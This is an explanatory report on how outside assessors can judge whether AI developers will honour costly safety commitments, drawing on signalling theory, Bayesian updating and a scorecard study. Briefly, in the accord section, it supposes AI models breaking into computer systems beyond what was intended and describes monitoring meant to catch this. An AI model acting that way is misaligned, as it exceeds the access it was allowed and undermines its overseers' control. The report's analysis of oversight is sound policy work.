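# Outside assessment of whether AI developers will honour costly safety commitments

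## What is promised, what is judged and who judges it

Since 2023, the companies that train and release the most capable AI models (AI developers) have made public promises about safety. Most are promises to take precautions, such as testing models for dangerous abilities or guarding them against theft. In a few, the company promises to stop training a model, or to keep it off the market, if it cannot make the model safe. The companies made most of these promises voluntarily, and they hold most of the information about whether they are keeping them. In outside assessment, people independent of a company try to judge whether it has kept its promises and whether it will keep them once they become expensive.

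Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, made one of the plainest safety commitments. In September 2023 it promised neither to train nor to release a model capable of catastrophic harm until it had safeguards that reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The promise still appeared at the start of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force from May 2025, though the company has since rewritten it. Suppose that, under that version, Anthropic had found that a new model could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, and that its defences against misuse were six months from ready. To keep its promise, Anthropic would have had to hold the model back for six months while competitors sold theirs.

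That makes it a *costly commitment*, a stated promise to act, or not to act, at a real loss of money, time, market position or political support. The *trigger* is the condition that makes the commitment fall due, in this case the model's dangerous ability. To *honour* the commitment, the developer must do what it required, as worded before the trigger occurred, once the trigger occurs.

Whether a company honours a commitment depends on its *ability* (can it do what it promised?) and its *willingness* (will it choose to when doing so becomes costly?). Anthropic had left itself two ways to keep its promise. The first was to have the safeguards ready, which depends largely on engineering ability. According to a 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute, developers did not know how to make language models reliably refuse dangerous requests without also making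 them refuse nearly everything else, and anyone who obtained a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, could undo the refusals altogether. The second was to hold the model back, which depends mostly on willingness, because any company that can survive the lost income can do it. A developer that fails at the engineering therefore faces a harder test of its intentions than it may have expected when it made the promise.

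### Three questions

People who ask whether a developer "keeps its promises" may be asking whether it kept a promise that has already fallen due, whether it is keeping one now where outsiders cannot see, or whether it will keep one that has not yet fallen due. The evidence is different for each question.

Judging whether a company kept a past promise requires the dated text, proof that the promise had fallen due, and a record of what the company then did. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute the access they had agreed to, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Both the companies and the institute knew whether access had been given, so a reporter could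 ask either of them. The report showed that access was late, but an assessor would need to know what date the parties had agreed on, if any, before calling it a breach.

A developer's present conduct is harder to assess when outsiders cannot see it. If a developer promises to protect its model weights from theft, outsiders cannot tell whether its security is good or bad until something is stolen. The company may publish a description of its security, but this is *disclosure*, information that the company chooses, or is required, to release. The assessor needs *verification*, which means checking the claim against evidence that the company did not select, such as an attempted break-in, access logs that the assessor picked out, or conversations with staff whom management did not nominate. All of these require cooperation from inside the company.

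Before a promise falls due, an assessor cannot observe whether the company keeps it and has to rely on indirect evidence. Evidence of the company's ability to keep the promise includes its finances, the state of its safeguards and the quality of its tests. Evidence of its willingness includes what it stands to lose, who inside it has the authority to stop a release, and how it behaved when an earlier promise began to conflict with its interests. Because this evidence is indirect, the assessor should give the answer as a probability.

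Assessments can mislead when an answer to one question is taken as an answer to another. A developer that publishes a safety policy by an agreed deadline has kept a promise and deserves credit for it, but publishing a document takes little sacrifice and is weak evidence of whether the company would shelve a finished model. Similarly, an auditor's finding in November that a company's controls are working does not predict what its board will do in March, when a rival has just released something better.

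### Five outcomes

When an assessor looks back at a costly commitment, the case will fall under one of five heads.

- Kept: the trigger arrived, and the company did what it had promised in the wording that stood beforehand.
- Trigger never declared: the company has not announced that the condition holds, so by its own account nothing has fallen due.
- Promise rewritten before it fell due: the company changed or withdrew the commitment while the trigger still lay ahead.
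- Broken: the trigger arrived while the commitment stood, and the company did something else.
- Cannot be told: the evidence open to the assessor fits more than one of the other four.

"Trigger never declared" covers two different situations. The model may lack the dangerous ability, in which case the company owes nothing. Or it may have the ability, and the company has missed it or kept quiet about it. If an outsider can show that the condition was met and that the company released the model anyway, the case moves to "broken". Outsiders usually can't show this, because it is so hard to tell whether the condition has been met.

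The Carnegie Endowment primer works through the weapons example. The ideal experiment would have determined people without expertise try to produce and release a weapon, some with the model's help and some without it, and count the successes. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers mostly ask the model questions about chemistry and biology, which is an easier task than the real one. A model that does badly on these questions is probably safe in this respect, but good results don't establish whether it is dangerous. Clumsy prompting can also hide an ability that a more skilful tester would have found, and a model that has memorised similar problems can appear to have an ability it lacks. Some developers allow for this by setting the trigger early, at signs that a model is approaching the threshold. Even so, a company has considerable room, in good faith or bad, to keep believing that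 it has not reached the threshold.

Rewriting a commitment poses another problem, because the company may be fully within its rights to do it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI policy, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause when it rewrote its policy in 2026. A company that amends a promise before it falls due hasn't broken it, but for anyone relying on the promise the result is much the same as a breach. An assessor who counted only breaches would give a clean record to a developer that withdrew every commitment just in time. Assessors therefore need to establish whether a promise was amended before or after it fell due. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its July 2026 version, ends with a log of changes going back to 2023, so they can find out which wording applied on a given day. However, usually only the company knows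 the day on which a model crossed a threshold.

### The promises themselves

Four sets of commitments matter most here, and nearly all of them mix cheap undertakings with costly ones.

The earliest is the set that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) gave to the Biden administration in July 2023. White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is the original text. There were eight promises. The companies would:

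- have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find flaws, a practice known as red-teaming;
- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
- protect unreleased weights;
- encourage outsiders to report vulnerabilities;
- develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images;
- publish what their models can and cannot do;
- study the risks to society;
- build systems that help with society's greatest problems.

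A large company can do most of this without giving up a product or a lead. Serious protection of weights is the main exception, because it costs money every year and slows staff down. None of the eight commitments has a trigger or requires a company to withhold anything. Within days of the announcement, Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had promised to red-team their models without saying how the results would affect the decision to release. The scope was also narrow. In the copy on OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, the promises about particular models apply only to models more powerful overall than the industry's current frontier, so a developer slightly behind the leader could release a model that they didn't cover. The companies intended these promises to last until regulation covered the same issues.

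The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed initially, including Zhipu of China, Mistral of France and Samsung of South Korea. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archive copy of the full text. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. This commitment was easy to meet, and anyone could check it because it had a deadline and a visible product. The costly commitment is in Paragraph IV, where the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds fixed in advance.

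The costly commitment leaves most of the judgement to the company making it. Each company defines its own thresholds, with "input from trusted actors", and decides for itself whether the remaining risk falls below them. The signatories also agreed that their approaches "may evolve in the future", provided they give their reasons in public, so a company could rewrite a promise before it falls due. They may also withhold commercially sensitive details if publishing them would do more harm than the benefit justifies. The companies did accept that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which gives an outside assessor one thing to check.

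The Seoul promise was largely that each developer would make further commitments in a *frontier safety framework*, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities of its models to safeguards. Anthropic's policy is one. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) and found the same basic structure in each one it studied. The developer names capability thresholds, commits to testing whether its models are approaching them, and promises tighter security and stronger safeguards on use when they do. The Carnegie Endowment calls this an "if-then commitment": if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay if it needs time to install them.

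Naming thresholds and running tests are easier for a developer than maintaining high-grade security and, above all, accepting delay. The 2024 frameworks differed on delay. OpenAI said it would not release a model that still scored above "medium" risk after safeguards, or further develop one that scored above "high". Anthropic committed to pausing as needed. Google DeepMind wrote that it would put a model on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise early-warning tests. That wording would have let Google keep working on a model that had reached a threshold without breaking its commitment. Developers have since revised these frameworks, so any judgement has to start from the version in force at the time.

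The latest of the four is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. "Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

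The one-page document has four steps, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length. Each company should run internal controls that monitor its models during training and use and ensure the models do not break into computer systems in unintended ways. It should assign an internal team to check that the controls work. It should also engage an independent external auditor or evaluator to do the same. Finally, an independent committee of its board should receive the reports and see that the company fixes the problems they uncover.

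The accord has no legal force. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it carries no penalties, names no auditors and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. Trump himself called it "morally binding". It might still be enforced indirectly. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* repeats a suggestion that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, could punish a company for breaking a public promise. The suggestion is only about what the agency could do, and a vaguer promise would make such a case harder to bring.

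Internal teams, board committees and regular meetings between the companies are only a small burden. An auditor with real access is a larger one, because the company must pay fees and give up some secrecy, though Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had already committed themselves to independent evaluators. The clause about break-ins could be a much heavier burden. A company that took it literally, and found that it could not ensure what the clause requires, would have to stop using the model. But the four steps don't tell companies to do this, and they set no threshold at which a company must hold a model back. In that respect the accord is less demanding than the Seoul commitments.

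The accord at least has deadlines. On 3 December 2026 the signatories agreed with administration officials to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They "will aim" to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027. Outsiders will soon be able to check whether each company has an auditor, but the deadlines do not determine what the auditor may see or what happens if it finds a fault that the company would rather not fix.

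### The assessors

In this report, an *assessor* is any outside person or body that judges a promiser's conduct or likely conduct. The term covers several quite different trades.

Scorecard groups grade companies by comparing what they publish with a list of criteria. Technical evaluators such as METR test models, often shortly before release, and some also examine a company's safety procedures. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) is a good short account of this work. Auditors check whether a company's controls operate as the company claims, and under the 2026 accord each company picks its own auditor. Government institutes, of which Britain's was among the first, do technical testing with state backing, though the Bletchley episode showed that they may still depend on developers for access. Regulators can demand documents and impose penalties, but only where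 a law gives them the power. Journalists work from leaks, documents and sources, and can publish what companies would rather keep private. Forecasters estimate the probability that a company will do a particular thing.

These groups answer different questions more than they compete. Scorecard groups and journalists deal mainly with past conduct and what is already visible. Evaluators, auditors, institutes and regulators can examine conduct the public can't see, as far as access or the law allows. Forecasters estimate whether developers will keep promises that have not yet fallen due. They seldom have any access themselves, so they have to base their estimates on what the others find.

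## Why a sincere promise may still be broken, and which actions are evidence of willingness

To estimate whether a developer will honour a commitment that is not yet due, a forecaster needs some idea of why companies break promises. Some never meant to keep them. But an honest company can also break its word, for a reason two economists described in the 1970s while studying governments.

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the example of a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build houses there, so it has no plans for dams and levees. If people were sure it would never build any, they would live elsewhere. But they know that once houses stand on the plain, the government's best course will be to protect them. So they build houses there, and the army's engineers then build the dams. The government may have been sincere when it refused protection,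 but it faces a different choice once the houses are up.

Economists call this problem *time inconsistency*, which means that a plan that was best when someone made it may no longer be best when it is time to carry it out. Patents are a closer parallel to AI developers' promises. A government offers inventors a temporary monopoly to encourage them to spend money on research. Once an invention exists, that money is already spent, so society would gain most by letting everyone copy the invention immediately.

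In their general argument, Kydland and Prescott compared two ways of choosing a later policy. A planner can fix the policy in advance, allowing for what people will do in the meantime because they expect it, or wait and pick whatever is best by then, taking those earlier decisions as given. The two methods lead to the same policy only if people's earlier decisions do not respond to the later policy, or if their response makes no difference to the result. The policies can differ even when people have only a rough idea of how the planner behaves.

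The planner who waits considers the whole future at every step, so waiting isn't short-sighted. A promise can also be broken without bad faith. Stokey (2003) pointed out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the surprising part of the result was that it did not require a greedy government or citizens with conflicting goals.

An AI developer gets much of the benefit of a safety promise early. A promise to withhold dangerous models may help it recruit researchers who worry about the risks, reassure customers and persuade legislators that a law can wait. By the time the company has finished a dangerous model that it could sell, the researchers have joined and the legislators have turned to other issues. A board that considers only future consequences will then see the whole cost of withholding the model and little of the benefit. A company also has a motive to break its promise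 that the economists' well-meaning planner lacked, because its shareholders collect the revenue while much of the danger falls on other people.

The same reasoning explains why a developer might want to restrict its own freedom. If everyone expects it to abandon its promise under pressure, the promise won't win it any trust. Similarly, in Kydland and Prescott's model of inflation, a government free to choose the best policy each year ended up with higher prices and no less unemployment than one required to keep prices stable.

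### When it pays to keep a promise

A simple condition shows what a company is weighing when the trigger arrives. A company that looks only at consequences will honour its commitment if

C < V + pS

where C is the cost of honouring it, V is what the company itself would pay for the safety gained, p is the chance that outsiders see a breach, and S is what the company loses if they do. S might include customers, staff, lawsuits and stricter regulation.

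Suppose holding back a model costs a company $2.0 billion, the company values the added safety at $0.5 billion, and it would lose $3.0 billion if outsiders caught it breaking its promise. If the chance of being caught is 0.3, keeping the promise is worth 0.5 + (0.3 × 3.0) = $1.4 billion, which is less than it costs, so the company breaks it. If the chance is 0.6, keeping the promise is worth 0.5 + (0.6 × 3.0) = $2.3 billion, so the company keeps it, although its leaders are equally sincere in both cases. The benefit equals the cost when the chance is 0.5.

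A close rival raises C, because customers who can't buy the withheld model will buy the rival's. Suppose C rises to 2.6. The company will now break its promise unless the chance of being seen is above 0.7, so a 0.6 chance is no longer enough. If C exceeds 3.5, it will break the promise even when it is certain to be caught. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) describes this as a collective action problem, in which even well-intentioned companies cannot afford better practices.

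One remedy is a promise that depends on what rivals do. AI Lab Watch, a website that follows developers' safety practices, proposed that where a precaution is costly and ineffective for one company acting alone, each company should commit to it on condition that all the other leading developers do the same. This would lower C, since no company would lose customers to a competitor that didn't take the precaution. But each company would need assurance that the others had really taken it, so AI Lab Watch wanted the companies to explain how they could get that assurance.

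Vague wording lowers p. An outsider has to find out what the company did and then show that it contradicts the promise. If the chance of the first is 0.8 and the chance of the second is 0.75, p is 0.6. If the promise says "appropriate safeguards" instead of giving a numerical threshold, the chance of proving a contradiction might fall to 0.3. That lowers p to 0.24 and the right-hand side to about 1.2, even though outsiders are just as likely to find out what the company did. Google DeepMind's 2024 wording on delay was vague in this way.

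Besides keeping or breaking the promise, the company can also rewrite it. With the figures that led it to keep its word, the company loses a net 1.5 by honouring the promise (the 2.0 less the 0.5 gained in safety) and 1.8 on average by breaking it. If withdrawing the promise openly before the trigger would bring criticism worth 1.0, the company loses least by withdrawing. A very clear promise under close scrutiny may therefore end up being amended, so an assessor who wants to predict the outcome should consider what the company would lose by amending the promise as well as by breaking it.

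These quantities also change over time. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) asked how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One difficulty, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that matters today might seem trivial to a state that such AI had made far richer and stronger. A milder version applies to companies. A fine or bad press that would have hurt a start-up may hardly affect the same company once a single model earns it billions. Openness can also become more burdensome. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, expected that this would probably make the voluntary arrangements under which developers share information with the government insufficient.

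The condition treats a company as one person with one set of preferences. In practice, a chief executive, a safety team and an investor may value V and S very differently, so the outcome depends on who has the final say at the time. The people also change. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem: a signal that was good evidence of someone's intentions loses its value when those intentions change or somebody else takes over. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (August 2026) listed the heads of ethics and of safety systems and a former head of mission alignment among recent departures from OpenAI. An assessment of OpenAI's willingness that relied on those people would need redoing.

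Staff can make a breach more damaging to the company by threatening to resign. Their pressure can also work the other way, as it did at OpenAI in November 2023, when employees' protests helped to bring back a chief executive whom the board had dismissed. A founder's sense of identity may matter too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that he left OpenAI over differences in "vision and approach", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. A founder with that history might accept large losses to avoid behaving like the company he left, or might not weigh the losses at all. This motive could be counted as part of V, but nobody outside the company, and perhaps nobody inside it, can put a figure on it before the commitment is tested. The condition is therefore more useful for working out which changes make a breach more likely than for calculating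 whether one will happen.

### Costly signals

A developer that intends to break its promise can publish the same words as one that intends to keep it, so assessors have to look at what developers do. The useful actions are *costly signals*, which a developer is more likely to take if it intends to keep its promise than if it doesn't, because of what it must give up to take them.

The theory began with a model of hiring in *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), in which an employer cannot tell good workers from poor ones before hiring them. Good workers are worth 2 to the employer and poor ones 1. Either kind can get an education, but each unit costs a poor worker 1 in money and effort and a good worker half that. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else.

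If the employer asks for 1.5 units, a poor worker who studied would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is worse than the 1 available without studying. A good worker who studies ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is better. Only the good workers study, so the employer's rule is right, even though education has made nobody more productive. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units has the same effect, because poor workers would also study if it were below 1, and good workers would not study if it were above 2.

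Education works as a signal in Spence's model because it is harder for less productive workers to obtain. Spence pointed out that if it were equally hard for both groups, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it. People often miss this when they judge AI companies. A large safety department is expensive, but if an unreliable developer could hire one for the same price and get the same credit for it, an assessor can learn very little from the department about the developer's willingness to honour its commitments.

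Political scientists took up the idea to explain how states make threats believable. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two methods. Leaders can *tie their hands* by arranging to suffer at home if they don't follow through, or *sink costs* by spending money up front, for example on mobilising troops. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these methods differ both in whether the signaller incurs the cost now or later and in whether the amount depends on keeping the promise. That gives four combinations, and he named the other two *instalment costs* and *reducible costs*.

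Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). The examples in the table are CSET's.

| Mechanism | When the promiser pays | Effect of keeping the promise | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | It pays nothing | Public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At once | None: the money has gone | Investment in facilities for testing |
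| Instalment costs | In the future, often in stages | None: it pays either way | Sustained verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At once | It recovers some of the cost | Investment in models that are easier to interpret |

CSET defines a costly signal as one for which the sender loses something if it backs down. This definition fits tied hands, but it doesn't fit building a testing laboratory, because the company has spent that money whether or not it backs down. The distinction matters because some of these actions change the company's later choice, while others can only reveal what kind of company it already was.

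Tying hands changes the developer's choice by raising S. For example, a developer could sign a contract to pay customers a penalty if it releases a model above a stated threshold. A public pledge also raises S, but only if somebody punishes the breach. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States seemed to gain by it. An AI company's customers are in a somewhat similar position, since a broken promise may bring them a better product sooner.

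Sunk costs don't change what a company gains or loses by breaking its promise later. They are evidence of willingness only if reliable companies are more willing than unreliable ones to bear them, and Patell and Guest explain why this may not be so. A state that plans to exploit its power has even more to gain from appearing restrained than a state that really is restrained, so it will make the same gesture and wait. Their argument assumes an overwhelming eventual gain. A company deciding whether to fund a test laboratory has less at stake, but if it expects to be spared regulation in return, it has a reason to fund one whatever it intends to do later.

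Instalment costs recur, so an assessor can check whether the company is still paying them. In August 2026, the technology journalist Heath (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that its expanded monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. The figure comes from OpenAI and does not cover all of the company's internal use, but outsiders can roughly estimate this kind of cost. The company can also stop paying. Quek distinguishes instalments that the signaller cannot escape from those it can cancel, and suggests that the second kind may need a tied-hands arrangement to back them.

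A company incurs a reducible cost when it pays early for something that makes its promise cheaper to keep. Quek compares this to someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed. A developer can do the same by building safeguards before a model needs them. Suppose it spends 0.8 in advance, which cuts the remaining cost of honouring the commitment from 2.0 to 1.2. It will now keep its word even when the chance of being seen is only 0.3, because 1.2 is less than 1.4.

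Patell and Guest suggest another version, in which the promiser places assets in escrow and forfeits them if it breaks the commitment. They admit that such schemes are largely untried for this purpose. The deposit must also be large where breaches are hard to detect. If the chance of detection is 0.3 and C is again 2.0, a developer would have to deposit more than 2.0, the full cost of honouring the promise, for the deposit to change its decision.

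Quek tested how people respond to the four mechanisms in experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that one country had threatened another with war over some territory, at a cost to itself of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and rated from 0 to 6 how likely it was to carry out the threat. For sunk costs, the average ratings were 3.42 at a cost of 0, 2.99 at 2 and 4.27 at 10. Tied hands produced the same pattern. For instalment costs the differences were smaller, and even a threat with a cost of 10 was not reliably more convincing than one with no cost. A cost of 2 helped only when costs were reducible, where the average ratings were 3.11, 4.04 and 4.95. The results suggest that audiences already discount token gestures, but they don't show which signals are accurate, because they measure what members of the public find convincing about an imaginary war.

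CSET's best-known corporate example is Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a product of similar ability. CSET counted this as an instalment cost because Anthropic had accepted a loss of future revenue to avoid encouraging a rush to market. CSET thought less of the document on GPT-4's risks that OpenAI published when it launched the model. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the CSET study, was on OpenAI's board at the time, and according to press accounts cited by Axios (2023), the study was a source of tension between the board and the chief executive, Sam Altman.

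The reading is plausible, but it depends on Claude having been ready to sell. According to a Tech Newsday headline, Amodei has said that Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT came out, though that is the company's own account. The delay is some evidence that Anthropic's leaders would give up revenue for caution in 2022. It is weaker evidence of what they would do with a large business to protect, because Anthropic was then a young firm with no product on the market. The delay also did not fulfil a published commitment, so it is not evidence of how Anthropic treats a promise that has become inconvenient.

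### How far an action should move the estimate

An assessor can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to work out how much weight a signal deserves. A developer is reliable, in this sense, if it would honour a particular commitment when the trigger arrived. Suppose an assessor initially gives a developer a 40% chance of being reliable, perhaps based on the record of similar promises. The developer then gives up a profitable launch on safety grounds. The assessor believes that 60% of reliable developers and 20% of unreliable ones would do this in the same position.

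Imagine a hundred such developers. Forty are reliable, and 24 of those give up the launch. Sixty are unreliable, and 12 of those do. Of the 36 that gave it up, 24 are reliable, so the probability rises from 0.40 to 0.67. In symbols:

P(reliable, given the action) = (0.40 × 0.60) / (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.20) = 0.67

Now suppose that half of the unreliable developers would also have given up the launch, perhaps because the product was not selling well in trials. That makes 30 of them alongside the 24 reliable ones, and the probability rises only to 0.44. The two cases differ only in how often an unreliable developer would have given up the launch, and press coverage of a company's sacrifices tends to leave that number out.

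Going ahead with the launch is also evidence. In the first set of figures, 16 reliable and 48 unreliable developers go ahead, so an assessor who sees a developer do this should lower the probability that it is reliable to 0.25. In the second set, the probability falls only to about 0.35. If unreliable developers can easily copy a signal, both its presence and its absence are weak evidence.

Adding up good deeds in this way can count the same decision more than once. If a developer postpones a launch, announces the postponement and publishes a report on the reasons, the three actions are largely one decision, and counting each at full strength would make the assessor far too confident. It also helps to write down the two percentages before finding out what the company did, since it is easy afterwards to persuade oneself that only a trustworthy company would have behaved that way.

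### Actions with more than one explanation

A company that delays a model for safety reasons may have needed to delay it anyway, because it is short of computing power or wants more time to fix faults that annoy customers. In April 2026, according to *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, Anthropic declined to release its Claude Mythos Preview model to the public because of its skill at cyberattacks, and gave selected partners access through Project Glasswing. A security expert in the Washington Examiner's *Security expert* dismissed the company's warnings as hype. Anthropic replied that the limited release allowed time for repairs, and that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software.

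If those figures are right, they are strong evidence against the charge of hype. They don't show how much Anthropic gave up, because a company can limit access to a truly dangerous model and still earn money and prestige from it. An assessor would want a release schedule from before anyone raised the safety concern, evidence that the product was otherwise ready, and the terms on which partners got access. If the model was scheduled for general sale in April and customers were waiting to pay for it, the delay is much stronger evidence of willingness.

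After OpenAI's pause in August 2026, Axios reported Toner's view that what matters is developers giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to. She is right about the safety of that particular model, which doesn't depend on the motive for pausing. But the motive matters when forecasting whether a company will pause again, because one that paused under compulsion may not do so next time if the compulsion is gone.

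Suppose a developer sets up a safety board that can block a release, but the developer can dissolve the board. Setting it up requires little sacrifice, and an unreliable developer could do it just as easily. Patell and Guest use the term *foreclosure guarantee* for a step that makes breaking a commitment difficult or impossible, and a board that management can abolish falls well short of that. The board still has some value because dissolving it would be visible, and if the company has to announce the decision and wait three months before acting on it, outsiders have time to object.

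OpenAI's experience shows that a board can have real formal power and still not decide the outcome. Altman had often cited the board's ability to fire him as a reason for governments to feel reassured. Dewey Murdick, CSET's director, called that ability a costly signal in comments to Axios in November 2023. By then the board had fired Altman, employees had revolted, and he was back in his job. Murdick thought that those who wanted to release products quickly now had the edge. An assessor of a safety board therefore needs to know who appoints and removes its members, and whether investors and staff would accept its decisions. The best evidence would be a case where the board stopped something profitable and its decision stood.

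A company's call for regulation may be weak evidence that it is willing to accept limits on itself, because the law may hurt its competitors more. The Washington Examiner opinion column *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* accuses Anthropic of seeking this kind of advantage. According to the column, Anthropic spent months lobbying for export controls on Nvidia chips, which its competitors rely on, and Amodei then protested when the government put export controls on Anthropic's own models.

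The accusation is weaker than it sounds, because restricting chip sales and restricting model sales are different policies, and someone could honestly support one and oppose the other. Even so, the episode does not help Anthropic's case much, because lobbying for regulation is weak evidence that a developer will keep its promises. Reliable developers will lobby for rules that bind everyone because such rules make their promises easier to keep, but unreliable ones will also lobby, perhaps to burden their rivals. Lobbying would be stronger evidence if a company backed a specific rule that burdened its own products most and kept supporting it when the legislature was about to pass it.

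### Costs that outsiders cannot see

All this assumes that an assessor can tell how much a developer sacrificed, and a serious objection is that outsiders cannot. Only the company knows what it expected to earn from a postponed model, or whether its engineers had already given up on it. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* acknowledges that commercial actors may think about costs differently from governments and from companies in other countries, and that not all signals are intentional. If outsiders reward sacrifice, a developer can also easily exaggerate by describing a cancelled product as one.

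Part of the answer is that the assessor can apply Bayes' rule without knowing the cost in dollars. The assessor does have to judge how much more often a reliable developer would take the action than an unreliable one, but a rough estimate is often possible. If between 20% and 50% of unreliable developers would give up the launch, the probability in the example is between 0.44 and 0.67. Even across that wide range, the action counts as evidence but not proof. Information about the schedule or the sales forecast would narrow the range, so the assessor has a reason to ask for those documents.

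Assessors can also give more weight to actions whose cost outsiders can see, such as a deposit held by a third party, a contract with a stated penalty, or safeguards that an independent tester has tried to defeat. Companies will learn what assessors look for, and the less reliable ones will copy whatever is easiest. Copying is less of a problem when the action is a deposit or a working safeguard, because it gives even an unreliable company a reason to keep its promise.

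## What published scorecards measure

Scorecard groups turn what a developer has published into a percentage or a letter. Whether a high score suggests that a company will keep its word when that becomes expensive depends on what the company earned points for, but such a compact result is easy to read that way regardless.

### From eight commitments to 480 judgements

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 White House commitments. Eight companies had joined the original seven in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024.

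The commitments include no criteria for judging whether a company has kept them, so the researchers first split the text into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the original wording. They divided the promise to protect model weights into three indicators: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. They divided the promise to report publicly on models into seven.

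The researchers then gathered what each of the 16 companies had published up to 31 December 2024, including blog posts, technical reports and safety policies, and used an AI search tool to find anything they had missed. Two of the authors independently scored each company 1 or 0 on each of the 30 indicators, with a source and a quotation to justify each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. Random guessing would have produced agreement roughly half the time, since about half of the final scores were 1s. All four authors discussed the other 117 and settled on a score for each. A company's result is the share of the 30 points that it earned.

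According to the journal's abstract, the average score was 52%. Overall scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The companies averaged 17% on the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero.

Elsewhere the paper gives averages of 53.3% overall and 22.9% for weight security. One company appears to explain the discrepancy in the weight security average. The text lists Palantir among the 11 companies that scored nothing on weight security, but the grid of scores in the longer version by Wang and colleagues gives Palantir all three points. With those points, the companies earned 11 of a possible 48, or 22.9%. Without them, the total is 8, or 17%. Three points for one company moved the group average by six percentage points, so small differences between scores deserve little attention.

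| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% |

Each indicator counts equally, so public reporting makes up 23% of a company's score and model-weight security 10%. These proportions reflect how many separate actions the White House text listed for each commitment, not how important the commitment is. On this measure, Google beats Microsoft by 77% to 73%. Counting the eight commitments equally would be just as defensible, and would put Microsoft ahead by 74% to 72%.

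### What the ones and zeros mean

Wang and colleagues gave a company a 0 if it had not taken the action, had taken it without saying so publicly, or had said so on a page the researchers did not find. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, was a promise to publish anything. A company could therefore have fully kept its promise on model weight security and still scored 0 for it.

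Companies also have a good reason to say little about security, since a detailed description of their defences would help an attacker. The researchers accept this but note that at least one company had disclosed enough to earn each of the three security points, so the others could probably have said more. They also ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, because they thought it fairer to let companies control their own scores by deciding what to publish. In an assessment of past promises, most of the zeros belong under "cannot be told" rather than "broken".

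A score of 1 can also mislead. Eight of the 16 companies made no models that produce sound or images, yet each received all four points for marking such material. Apple, which did make such models, received none. Every company got a point for belonging to a forum where developers can share information, because all 16 had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers had decided to credit a constructive step even when other conduct contradicted it, because the White House had not said what "protecting children" required. They questioned whether such vague commitments meant anything.

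### Checking the Seoul promise

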